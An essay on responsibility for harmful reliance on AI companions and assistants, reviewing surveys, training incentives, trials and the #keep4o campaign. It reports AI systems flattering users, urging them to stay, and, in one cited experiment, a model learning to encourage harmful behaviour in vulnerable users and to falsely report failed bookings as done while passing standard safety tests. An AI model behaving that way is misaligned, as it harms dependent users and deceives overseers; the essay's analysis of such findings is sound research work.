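# Who is responsible when people come to rely harmfully on AI: the user's choice or the system's design

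## What harmful reliance is and what it means to be responsible for it

More than a billion people use AI systems, and some of them rely on these systems for company, reassurance or decisions in ways that damage their lives. The products fall roughly into two groups, companions and assistants. A companion, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot built or marketed for friendship, romance or emotional support. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a general-purpose product for writing, coding or looking things up, though some people use it for company too. When reliance becomes harmful, some people hold the adult user responsible for continuing to use the product, while others hold the company responsible for making it hard to stop.

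### Reliance, harm and dependence

Reliance means regularly depending on an AI system for comfort, advice, judgement or work. Much of it is useful, but it becomes harmful reliance, or over-reliance, when it leaves the user worse off, for example in health, relationships, skill or control over their own time. Emotional dependence is reliance in which the user feels unable to cope without the AI's company or reassurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, describes it more clinically as intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings.

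To judge whether reliance on AI has left someone worse off, we have to compare their life with the one they would have had without the product, or with a differently designed one. That comparison is hard to make. One respondent to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a national survey from Elon University in the United States, described living in isolation because of poor health and relying on AI to meet social needs. That person relies heavily on AI and may well be lonely, but might have been lonelier in either alternative. The same difficulty affects statistics about heavy users. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier AI use, so unhappiness among heavy users does not by itself show that the product made them unhappy.

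Practical reliance, meaning reliance on AI for advice, decisions and work, is the easier kind to judge because there is often a right answer to check against. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. People's skills can also decline. In a clinical study cited in the same review, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

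Losing a skill is not always harmful, though. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The paper says an interaction disempowers a person when it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less faithful to their values. By that standard, losing a skill matters when it has one of these effects. The clinicians' loss is therefore more worrying than the navigator's, because a clinician who cannot spot a tumour unaided will have difficulty noticing when the AI has missed one. The paper also says that people defer to others all the time, and that this is harmful only when it distorts what they believe, value or do.

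When someone turns to an AI for comfort, there is no right answer to check. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, point out that a threshold based on intensity would require somebody to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. They instead define "emotional overreliance" as reliance that is compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. They record harm separately, so by their definition a person can over-rely without being worse off. Separating the warning sign from actual harm is useful even for those who keep "over-reliance" for the harmful cases. Harm does occur, as when the companion app Soulmate shut down and some of its users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

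Emotional and practical reliance often mix in one person. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults perceive their own dependence on AI, found emotional effects in general-purpose use, although very few participants used chatbots for companionship. Bengio and colleagues likewise cite research on people who accidentally formed relationships with ordinary assistants while using them for work. The 12 studies in a recent review do not establish that such reliance is addiction, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*.

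### How common it is

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so the newsletter Platformer put the number of people showing these signs at 1.2 million. By December 2026 ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. The same rate would now give 1.8 million people, but both the models and the users have changed since October 2025, so there is no particular reason to expect the rate to be the same.

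OpenAI looks for patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Such attachment comes close to harmful reliance, but the company infers it from text, so it cannot see whether a user's friendships have suffered and will miss people who never write about the problem.

Overcounting can be large too, because the condition is rare. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 has the problem, and that a detector catches 90% of those users while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everybody else. Out of a million users, it flags 900 correctly and 999 wrongly. The measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true one, and more than half of the people flagged don't have the problem. These numbers are only an illustration, but OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to catch enough real cases, and warns that small differences in measurement can shift the results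 significantly.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran automated classifiers over about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe reliance or dependency, which they recognised by remarks such as not being able to get through the day without Claude, in roughly 1 conversation in 2,500. Severe attachment appeared in 1 in 1,200, and mild forms of each in about 1 in 150. Converting these rates into a share of users would require knowing how the conversations are spread among users, because one person who opens ten conversations a day accounts for seventy in a week. Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to single transcripts, and a habit that builds up over months may leave little trace in any one of them.

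Among users of dedicated companions the numbers are far higher. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, leaving out pure role-play. They found at least one behaviour relevant to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and evidence of harm in 10.5%. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the two most common behaviours were sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, which plenty of contented users presumably do. Compulsive return to the chatbot appeared once. Much of the recorded harm consisted of anger, sadness and other negative emotions, and one conversation contained evidence of a divorce. The donors were also volunteers, since only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to share their data. The uneven spread of the behaviour does seem informative, as five conversations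 held 60.7% of all the messages marked for overreliance.

Surveys reach a broader public but mostly measure use. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reported that 27% of American adult internet users turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, the most common of which was entertainment. The shares are smaller for narrower uses. Nguyen and colleagues cite US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, compared with 12% of teenagers for emotional support or advice. Among adults who used generative AI, nearly a third had sought help with their mental health from it, according to a study described in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026).

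A few questions in the Elon survey do come closer to measuring dependence. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed it, polled 1,000 people from the 27% group online, with a margin of error of 3.68 points. Of these, 24% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, or about 6% of adult internet users. That alone doesn't show harm, since people also miss things that are good for them. In the same poll, 11% said they would rather have a conversation with AI than with friends or family, and 20% said they had asked an AI whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent.

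None of these figures measures the share of people left worse off by reliance. Measuring that would require following the same people over time and comparing them with similar people who used the products less or differently. Bengio and colleagues report that little such long-term research exists and that outside researchers have limited access to the companies' data.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

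Arguments about who is responsible often treat several questions as one. Suppose a van's brakes fail on a hill and it hits a wall. The driver caused the crash in the sense that she was driving, but she did nothing wrong. The mechanic who skipped a step in last week's service is to blame. The garage that employs him is legally liable for the damage, even if its owner was careful. The manufacturer has broken no rule, but it may be best placed to prevent the next crash, because it could redesign a part that mechanics too easily fit the wrong way round.

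A person causes a harm by helping to bring it about, and most harms have several causes. The person is to blame only if they also had good reason to act differently, could have known this, and could have done so. Legal liability depends on the jurisdiction's rules, which sometimes impose it without blame. The duty to prevent the harm from happening again falls most naturally on whoever has the knowledge and power to change things without undue burden.

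Responsibility for harmful reliance on AI can be divided among at least five parties. A model developer trains the underlying model, and a product company builds the app around it, including its memory, notifications and persona. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, but a companion company may build on a model that another firm trained. The third party is the user. If the user is a child or teenager, the parents are a fourth, and they now have some means of supervision. For example, OpenAI's parental controls send parents safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Finally, a regulator can set rules for every product on the market.

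Published disagreements look different once one asks which sense of "responsibility" is meant. Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, place responsibility first with makers and regulators. They consider it neither fair nor effective to expect individuals to resist systems that companies have engineered to encourage reliance. The claim about fairness concerns blame, while the claim about effectiveness concerns prevention and could be true even if users deserved much of the blame.

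Anthropic's researchers seem to take the opposite side when they write that users "are not being passively manipulated" but ask for verdicts and ready-made messages, which Claude provides. This is mostly a claim about causes, though, and it comes from a company describing its own product. It doesn't settle who should prevent the harm, and the same post proposes both better safeguards and user education.

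A company that never meant to foster dependence is less blameworthy than one that planned it, but once it knows that a feature fosters dependence, its duty to fix that feature is much the same. At a 2025 workshop that Cheong, Chen and colleagues describe in *Emotional Reliance on AI*, thirteen researchers sorted the features that foster emotional reliance into deliberate choices and by-products. They mostly saw instant replies and emotional consistency as deliberate, and most of the technical training methods as by-products. They placed engagement maximisation near the boundary.

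### An invented case: Maya

Maya, a hypothetical 34-year-old, starts using an AI assistant for work. Within four months she is talking to it for comfort three hours a night and seeing her friends less. She tries twice to cut down and fails both times. The product stores what she tells it and brings it up again later. Its replies praise her, and when she says goodnight, it sends a message asking her to stay.

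Her reliance began as practical and became emotional. She has lost time with friends and some control over her evenings, so the reliance looks harmful, provided she would have kept more of both without the product or with a different version of it. It is less clear that she is emotionally dependent. Her failure to cut down is evidence of dependence, but the facts do not include a feeling that she could not cope alone. She has no diagnosis or physical injury, and because she is 34, her parents' responsibility is not at issue. A classifier applied to one of her conversations might detect the comfort-seeking but would probably miss her two failed attempts to stop.

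Maya's choices and the product's replies both plausibly helped cause the result. Blame is harder to assign because it is unclear whether anyone at the company intended the goodnight message or knew of its effect. Regardless of blame, the company is better placed to prevent such harm, since it could remove the message for every user at once, while Maya can change only her own evening habits.

Four frameworks can help assess a case like hers. On the user-autonomy view, she is responsible for the habit if she would approve of it after informed, unpressured thought. In the ethics of choice architecture (the arrangement of options, defaults and obstacles around a decision), the test is whether the product steers her against her own interests or intentions. Addiction research is relevant to how much control she has lost and how far that loss reduces her blame. Under the law of defective design,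 the company may be liable if the product's intended design made it unreasonably dangerous. Claimants often try to show this by pointing to a feasible safer version.

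## How training and product features produce reliance

All four frameworks depend partly on whether Maya formed her habit because of how the company trained and built her assistant, or would have formed it with almost any chatbot. The case against the design is that the developer trains the model on users' reactions, such as whether they approve of a reply or keep talking after it, and the model learns to produce more of what pleased them. Memory and a warm persona may add to the appeal. People then use the product for longer, which supplies data for training the next version.

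Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, trace a similar chain from commercial incentives and badly chosen training objectives to harmful traits and then to harms, but they present its links as hypotheses to test. Raedler, Swaroop and Pan, in *AI Companions Are Not The Solution To Loneliness*, argue more confidently that many of the harms are foreseeable and preventable results of design choices. The evidence is much stronger for some links than for others.

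### From users' reactions to a new model

A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining several scores, including ones for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

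The weight on each score can change which reply comes out ahead. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a friend, and the model can either flatter her or tell her she was partly wrong. For quality, the honest reply scores 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. For likely approval, the honest reply scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If it counts for 40%, the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.68. I invented these numbers, but they show how a model can become sycophantic without anyone at the company wanting it to.

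Companies have tried using several kinds of user reaction as training signals. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early, direct attempt to increase engagement on the chatbot platform Chai. Researchers trained a program to predict engagement from 50 million partial conversations, with labels such as how many more messages the user sent. The chatbot then drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest predicted engagement.

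Training on approval can have different side effects from training on engagement. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a live test of models trained to attract "Love" reactions. A moderately optimised version got 9.7% more of these reactions than the baseline, and an aggressively optimised one got 28% more. The aggressive version also began ending conversations unnecessarily rather than prolonging them. So a model's behaviour seems to depend on exactly what the company measures.

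The harm from reliance tends to appear after all these signals have been collected. Maya can press thumbs-up on a comforting reply, but she has no button to report months later that a friendship has lapsed. Even if she complained then, the developer could hardly trace the complaint to one of several thousand replies. Knox and colleagues compare serving a user's immediate wishes to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit.

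In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users told a therapy-style chatbot about temptations such as drug use and rewarded it for encouraging them, which the model learned to do within a few rounds of training. In another setting, where a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through.

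The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users willing to reward harmful encouragement, and gave those users background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change. A product could therefore look safe on average while mistreating the people most likely to depend on it.

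The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often, because language models played the users and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm.

A milder problem appeared in a real product, ChatGPT, after OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. This is the same shift in weights as in the quarrel example, although OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment.

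OpenAI's testing failed for a related reason. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI thus took user approval as evidence that the model was fine, although the same kind of signal had probably helped to distort it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

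OpenAI apparently used such signals well beyond that one update. According to a Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quoted on a personal web page, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and the company trained GPT-4o on their choices. Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff warned against overusing them.

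When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. Their loyalty shows that they valued the model, but it doesn't tell us whether the model was good for them.

### What sycophancy does to the person who receives it

The chain holds only if people prefer replies that serve them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

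In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Compared with the other group, people whose model endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they thought its answers were better, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions.

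This is good evidence that a reply can win approval while making someone's judgement worse, assuming the endorsement was undeserved. It is weaker evidence of dependence, despite the paper's title. Participants said after a single conversation that they intended to return, but nobody measured whether they did or whether they felt unable to cope without the model. The experiments also lacked a neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking a model that criticised them.

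In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies. A warm, human-sounding reply affected people's judgement of the conflict no more than a machine-like one with the same content. Tone might still affect attachment, which takes longer to form.

### Warmth, memory and the gap between liking and wanting

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied tone over a longer period. They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, a numerical adjustment to a model's internal activity, to increase or decrease the relationship-seeking behaviour of Llama-3.1-70B. At the highest setting, the model joked, claimed to have emotions and experiences of its own, and showed a personal interest in the user.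 At the lowest, it was cold and formal. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or British politics, with a model that either could or could not remember earlier chats.

The researchers tested whether people might keep wanting the AI while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. They measured liking by asking how engaging and likeable the model was. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the others more so.

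People's desire for the AI's company did not fade in the same way. Over the month, those with a relationship-seeking model reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and the difference grew. At the end, they were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Meanwhile, they felt less and less understood by the model.

The first-session ratings matter most for training because developers typically collect preferences from single interactions. In this trial, a developer who relied on those ratings would have overestimated the warm model's lasting advantage almost threefold.

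Two details make the gap between liking and wanting less alarming. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, so some of it may be ordinary regret that something is ending. Kirk and colleagues also let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Overall, 44% did, but the rates did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models.

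The relationship-seeking versions increased attachment but had no detectable effect on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations), loneliness or social connection. They lifted people's mood a little more after each chat, though this advantage shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A separate group of 1,506 people, who had only one conversation, did about as well as those who discussed their emotions for a month. This suggests that the gap between the emotional and political groups reflects a missed benefit more than a direct harm, although the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies.

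Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting, 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and were lower at the maximum. Kirk and colleagues placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to that peak.

Memory had little effect, although participants noticed it, rating the model's memory at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without. It made the model seem slightly more like a friend but no more engaging, and mostly had no detectable effect on other outcomes. A warm manner may create much of the same impression, since even people without the feature found the relationship-seeking versions more personalised. Four weeks of short chats may also be too little for memory to matter. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In Maya's case, the product's references to what she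 once told it are therefore a less well-supported cause than its praise.

### The ChatGPT trial and the problem of time

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial with ChatGPT itself, rather than a modified open model like the one Kirk and colleagues used. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or a free choice), which made nine combinations.

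After adjustment for time spent, users of the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than text users by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and users of the neutral voice by 0.07 points. Both voice groups were also slightly less lonely. Having personal conversations was associated with slightly more loneliness than having open-ended ones, but with less dependence. These differences are small, but several count against the simple theory that a more human-like product makes people more dependent.

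However, the adjustment for time makes the results hard to interpret. People used the text version for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.56 and the engaging voice for 6.16. If a voice makes people dependent by getting them to talk longer, comparing only people who talked equally long removes that part of the effect.

Adjusting for time spent can also undo the benefit of randomisation. Someone who spends ten minutes a day with plain text may be lonelier to begin with than someone who spends ten minutes with an engaging voice, because the text user talked that long with less encouragement from the product. A safer comparison would include everyone in each condition, however long they talked.

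Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Participants chose how long to talk, so this finding is observational even though the trial was randomised. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

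The trial had other gaps. According to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so the trial could not capture any change during that week.

Longer use can influence the next model as well as the user. If a developer collects ratings message by message, Maya's three hours a night give her 36 times as many chances to shape the next version as someone who chats for five minutes a night. People who left because they found the product cloying give no more ratings. Unless the developer corrects for this, training will favour the tastes of the heaviest users. Kirk and colleagues found that people who were sadder to part from the AI were also keener to seek AI companionship later, which is consistent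 with such a feedback loop. But nobody in these trials retrained a model on the participants' reactions, so the effect on the next model remains an inference.

### Companions compared with other activities

Comparing one chatbot with another cannot show whether people would be better off without either. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment with a control group. People felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion, and on most days they were less lonely than the control group. The control group's loneliness also fell over the week, possibly because the daily check-ins felt caring. The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, which may have skewed the results towards those who enjoyed the chats. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that a companion can relieve loneliness in the short term.

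A three-week trial gives some reason to doubt that AI companions are inherently addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes how 183 people were randomly assigned to chat daily with a companion or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

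The trial had only about 90 people in each group. At that size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a modest benefit or harm.

### How much comes from the design and how much from the user

A link between heavy use and loneliness does not show that the product caused the loneliness, because existing vulnerabilities can drive heavier use. A divorce, for instance, may have caused both. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of active users of companion chatbots, found that heavier users had smaller social networks but could not establish which came first. It found no direct link between session length and loneliness. The two groups with the most problematic use were "lonely moderate users" and "fulfilled dependent users", so people with problematic use were not always lonely.

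Following people over time gives some evidence about cause and effect, but doesn't settle it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. The same pattern could appear if users' lives were already getting worse. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the missing people, but its accuracy depends on assumptions about why they left.

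Self-selection can distort comparisons between product features. Phang and colleagues found that voice conversations on ChatGPT triggered most of their detectors of emotional content three to ten times as often as text conversations did. But when a trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were more emotional. The trial had set tasks and unusual participants, but a likely explanation is that people who wanted an emotional conversation had been choosing voice.

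The trial also roughly indicates how much the users themselves mattered. Fang and colleagues estimate that someone who scored one standard deviation above average for dependence after the first week would score about 0.55 points higher at the end than someone with an average score, five times the 0.11-point difference between the engaging voice and text. But the first-week score already includes any effect the product had that week, and every condition used a version of ChatGPT.

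The second problem is that the share of variation in reliance due to design depends on how much the designs differ, so no single percentage can apply to all products and users. If every van in a town has the same faulty brakes, the brakes cause crashes, but all the differences in crash rates come from the drivers and the roads.

Kirk and colleagues compared designs that differed more sharply, relationship-seeking models and relationship-avoiding ones. They looked for people whose sadness at parting grew while their liking fell, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency forming, though it is far from a diagnosis. They found it in 23% of participants and estimated one extra case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Together with their odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of about 25% with relationship-seeking models and 21% with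 relationship-avoiding ones. The relationship-seeking design would then account for roughly one in six of the cases among people who had it, and the rest would have occurred with a relationship-avoiding model too.

The estimate was one extra case for every 11 people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics. On that estimate, the combination accounts for about a third of the cases in that group. However, the researchers assigned the topics, whereas people outside a trial mostly choose their own. Emotional topics raised reliance, such as acting on the AI's advice or wanting to bring it one's problems, by 8.6 points, while a relationship-seeking model raised it by 2.7. The model's manner had a larger effect than the topic on how well people felt it understood them. So the user's choice of subject and the developer's choice of persona both matter, but for somewhat different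 outcomes.

User and product also influence each other within a conversation. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) found in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* that control passed back and forth from turn to turn when 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion called Day.

Sycophantic AI can influence people who were not already distressed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the effects of sycophancy held up after the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and familiarity with AI. People who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it swayed their judgement just as much.

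Serious dependence may be concentrated in a few people, so averages can hide it. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and found that most users rarely or never triggered a given detector of emotional content, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. For a small group, the share of conversations that triggered it rose over time, and the researchers could not tell whether the model or events in the users' lives explained the rise.

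If a design badly harmed 1 user in 200, lowering that person's emotional health by a full standard deviation, and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.005 standard deviations. That is a tenth of the smallest harm that Kirk and colleagues' confidence interval would rule out. Their null result is reassuring about typical users but provides little evidence about someone like Maya. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) reviews earlier studies and similarly concludes that the effects of companions vary with people's circumstances and patterns of use.

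Randomised trials can separate these causes if researchers randomise the right thing. To find out whether a product harms people overall, they would compare people who get it with people who get no chatbot or some other activity. To test a feature, they would compare two versions that differ only in that feature, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. To test the effect of long use, they would have to randomise how long people use the product, for instance by limiting some accounts to half an hour a day. To find out whether a design is worse for lonely people, they would need enough lonely participants in each group to compare its effect on them with its effect on everyone else.

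For Maya's case, the most informative trial would recruit people who already spend hours a night with an assistant. It would remove the praise, the stored memories or the message asking the user to stay for some of them, chosen at random, and follow everyone for several months. None of the trials described here did this. A company could do it with little technical difficulty, since OpenAI already tests new versions on small groups of users before launch. But Phang and colleagues argue that users should have to opt in to experiments on their emotional well-being, and the people who agree may not be the ones who rely on the product most.

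## User autonomy and the developer's foresight and control

Even if a trial showed that the goodnight message kept Maya on the app longer in the evenings, a defender of user autonomy could still hold her responsible, because she is an adult and could have closed the app. Many users of these products would agree and would object to anyone closing it for them.

### The case for leaving the choice to the user

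John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain an adult only to prevent harm to other people. It may warn her or argue with her for her own good, but not compel her. Mill thought a person usually knows and cares more about her own circumstances than any official does. He also thought that choosing how to live is part of living well, even for someone who sometimes chooses badly.

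Companions have benefits as well as risks. Daily chats relieved loneliness in the week-long experiment with a control group, and some people have few alternatives, like the survey respondent isolated by poor health. Some autistic users relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put them into words, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 that cites Forbes.

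Outsiders are also poor judges of unusual attachments. Someone who hears that Maya spends three hours a night with a chatbot may see a symptom, while she may be comparing it with three hours of television. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, which is a reason to hesitate before treating an attachment as harmful because it seems strange.

Restrictions meant to protect users can also harm them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites research finding that when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users experienced the change as the death of their companion. Even a harmless restriction can be insulting. A company that cut Maya off after an hour would be treating her as unable to run her own evenings, and she might reasonably resent that even if she slept better.

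These are good reasons to let Maya use the product, but they don't show that the company may build it however it likes. A climber who accepts the dangers of a mountain has not accepted a rope that the manufacturer knew was weak. The case for user responsibility is therefore strongest for risks that come with having a companion at all, such as enjoying its company more than other people's. It is weaker for risks that the company could remove without spoiling what the user came for, such as those created by the goodnight message, since Maya could have had the comfort she came for without it.

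### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some users claimed this choice as theirs when they protested the removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who snatches away a child's plate.

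Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The posts that mentioned losing a choice were not clearly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship, so the demand for choice seems to have been partly separate from the attachment. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are hardly typical users.

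Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found a similar pattern in a larger collection of 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts, made between August 2025 and March 2026. In the posts that made an explicit demand, users most often wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them (46%). They also asked for more user control (20%) and objected to stigma, such as being described as addicted or delusional (13%). So the campaign wanted both freedom for users and accountability from the company. These percentages are provisional, because GPT-4o mini sorted the posts and Wu has not yet checked how reliably it classified the demands.

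On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, about two weeks before it took effect. It said that newer models now had the warmth and customisation that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that almost everyone had moved on. It also promised a version of ChatGPT for adults, based on "treating adults like adults". The #keep4o movement called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had started building their own versions of the model.

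Petitioners also disputed OpenAI's figure of 0.1% daily use. They pointed out that ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 by default and that free users could not select GPT-4o. This is a fair objection to using the figure to measure how many people wanted the model.

The campaign has continued since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside the company's headquarters in San Francisco. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or at least promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports that by 11 October the main petition had 23,930 signatures and OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners. On 14 October the company gave notice that it would shut down the last two dated versions of GPT-4o still available to developers. It lists the shutdown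 date as 14 January 2027.

People the model harmed are unlikely to have signed the petition, and several wrongful-death lawsuits name the model, as Small (2026) notes in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*.

The protests also conflate the claim that adults should be free to use GPT-4o with the claim that OpenAI must keep providing it. Mill's principle would count against a government that banned the model to protect its adult users, but it does not oblige a company to keep running a product. If OpenAI owed these users something, the better reason is that it had encouraged them to rely on the model. That would support a duty to give them reasonable notice and help them move their work and routines elsewhere, but not a duty to keep the model running forever.

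### When a choice is one's own

Respecting Maya's choice assumes that the choice is really hers. For a choice to be a person's own, philosophers usually require that she has enough information, can weigh it and has not been manipulated. Many also require reflective endorsement, which means that she approves of her habit after informed, unpressured thought.

Harry Frankfurt developed the idea behind this last condition in a 1971 article, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People have desires about their own desires. Frankfurt imagined two addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and does not want to act on it, while the other is happy to act on it. Only the second acts on a desire he accepts as his own.

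Gerald Dworkin added that such approval counts only if the person reached it independently, without deception or manipulation. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he put more weight on the ability to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about a contented user who could not stop if she tried. She resembles Frankfurt's happy addict, but she may lack the ability Dworkin emphasized.

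Maya knows that she is talking to software and that it is late. She probably doesn't know that developers train models on users' approval, or whether the company has tested how the goodnight message affects people. She can choose freely without knowing everything, just as people can freely decide to ski without reading the accident statistics. Her ignorance matters more if the company has information that would change her mind, such as an internal test showing that the message keeps people up.

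There is little serious doubt that she has the capacity to make her own decisions, but her two failed attempts to cut down raise a narrower question about self-control, which is a matter for addiction research.

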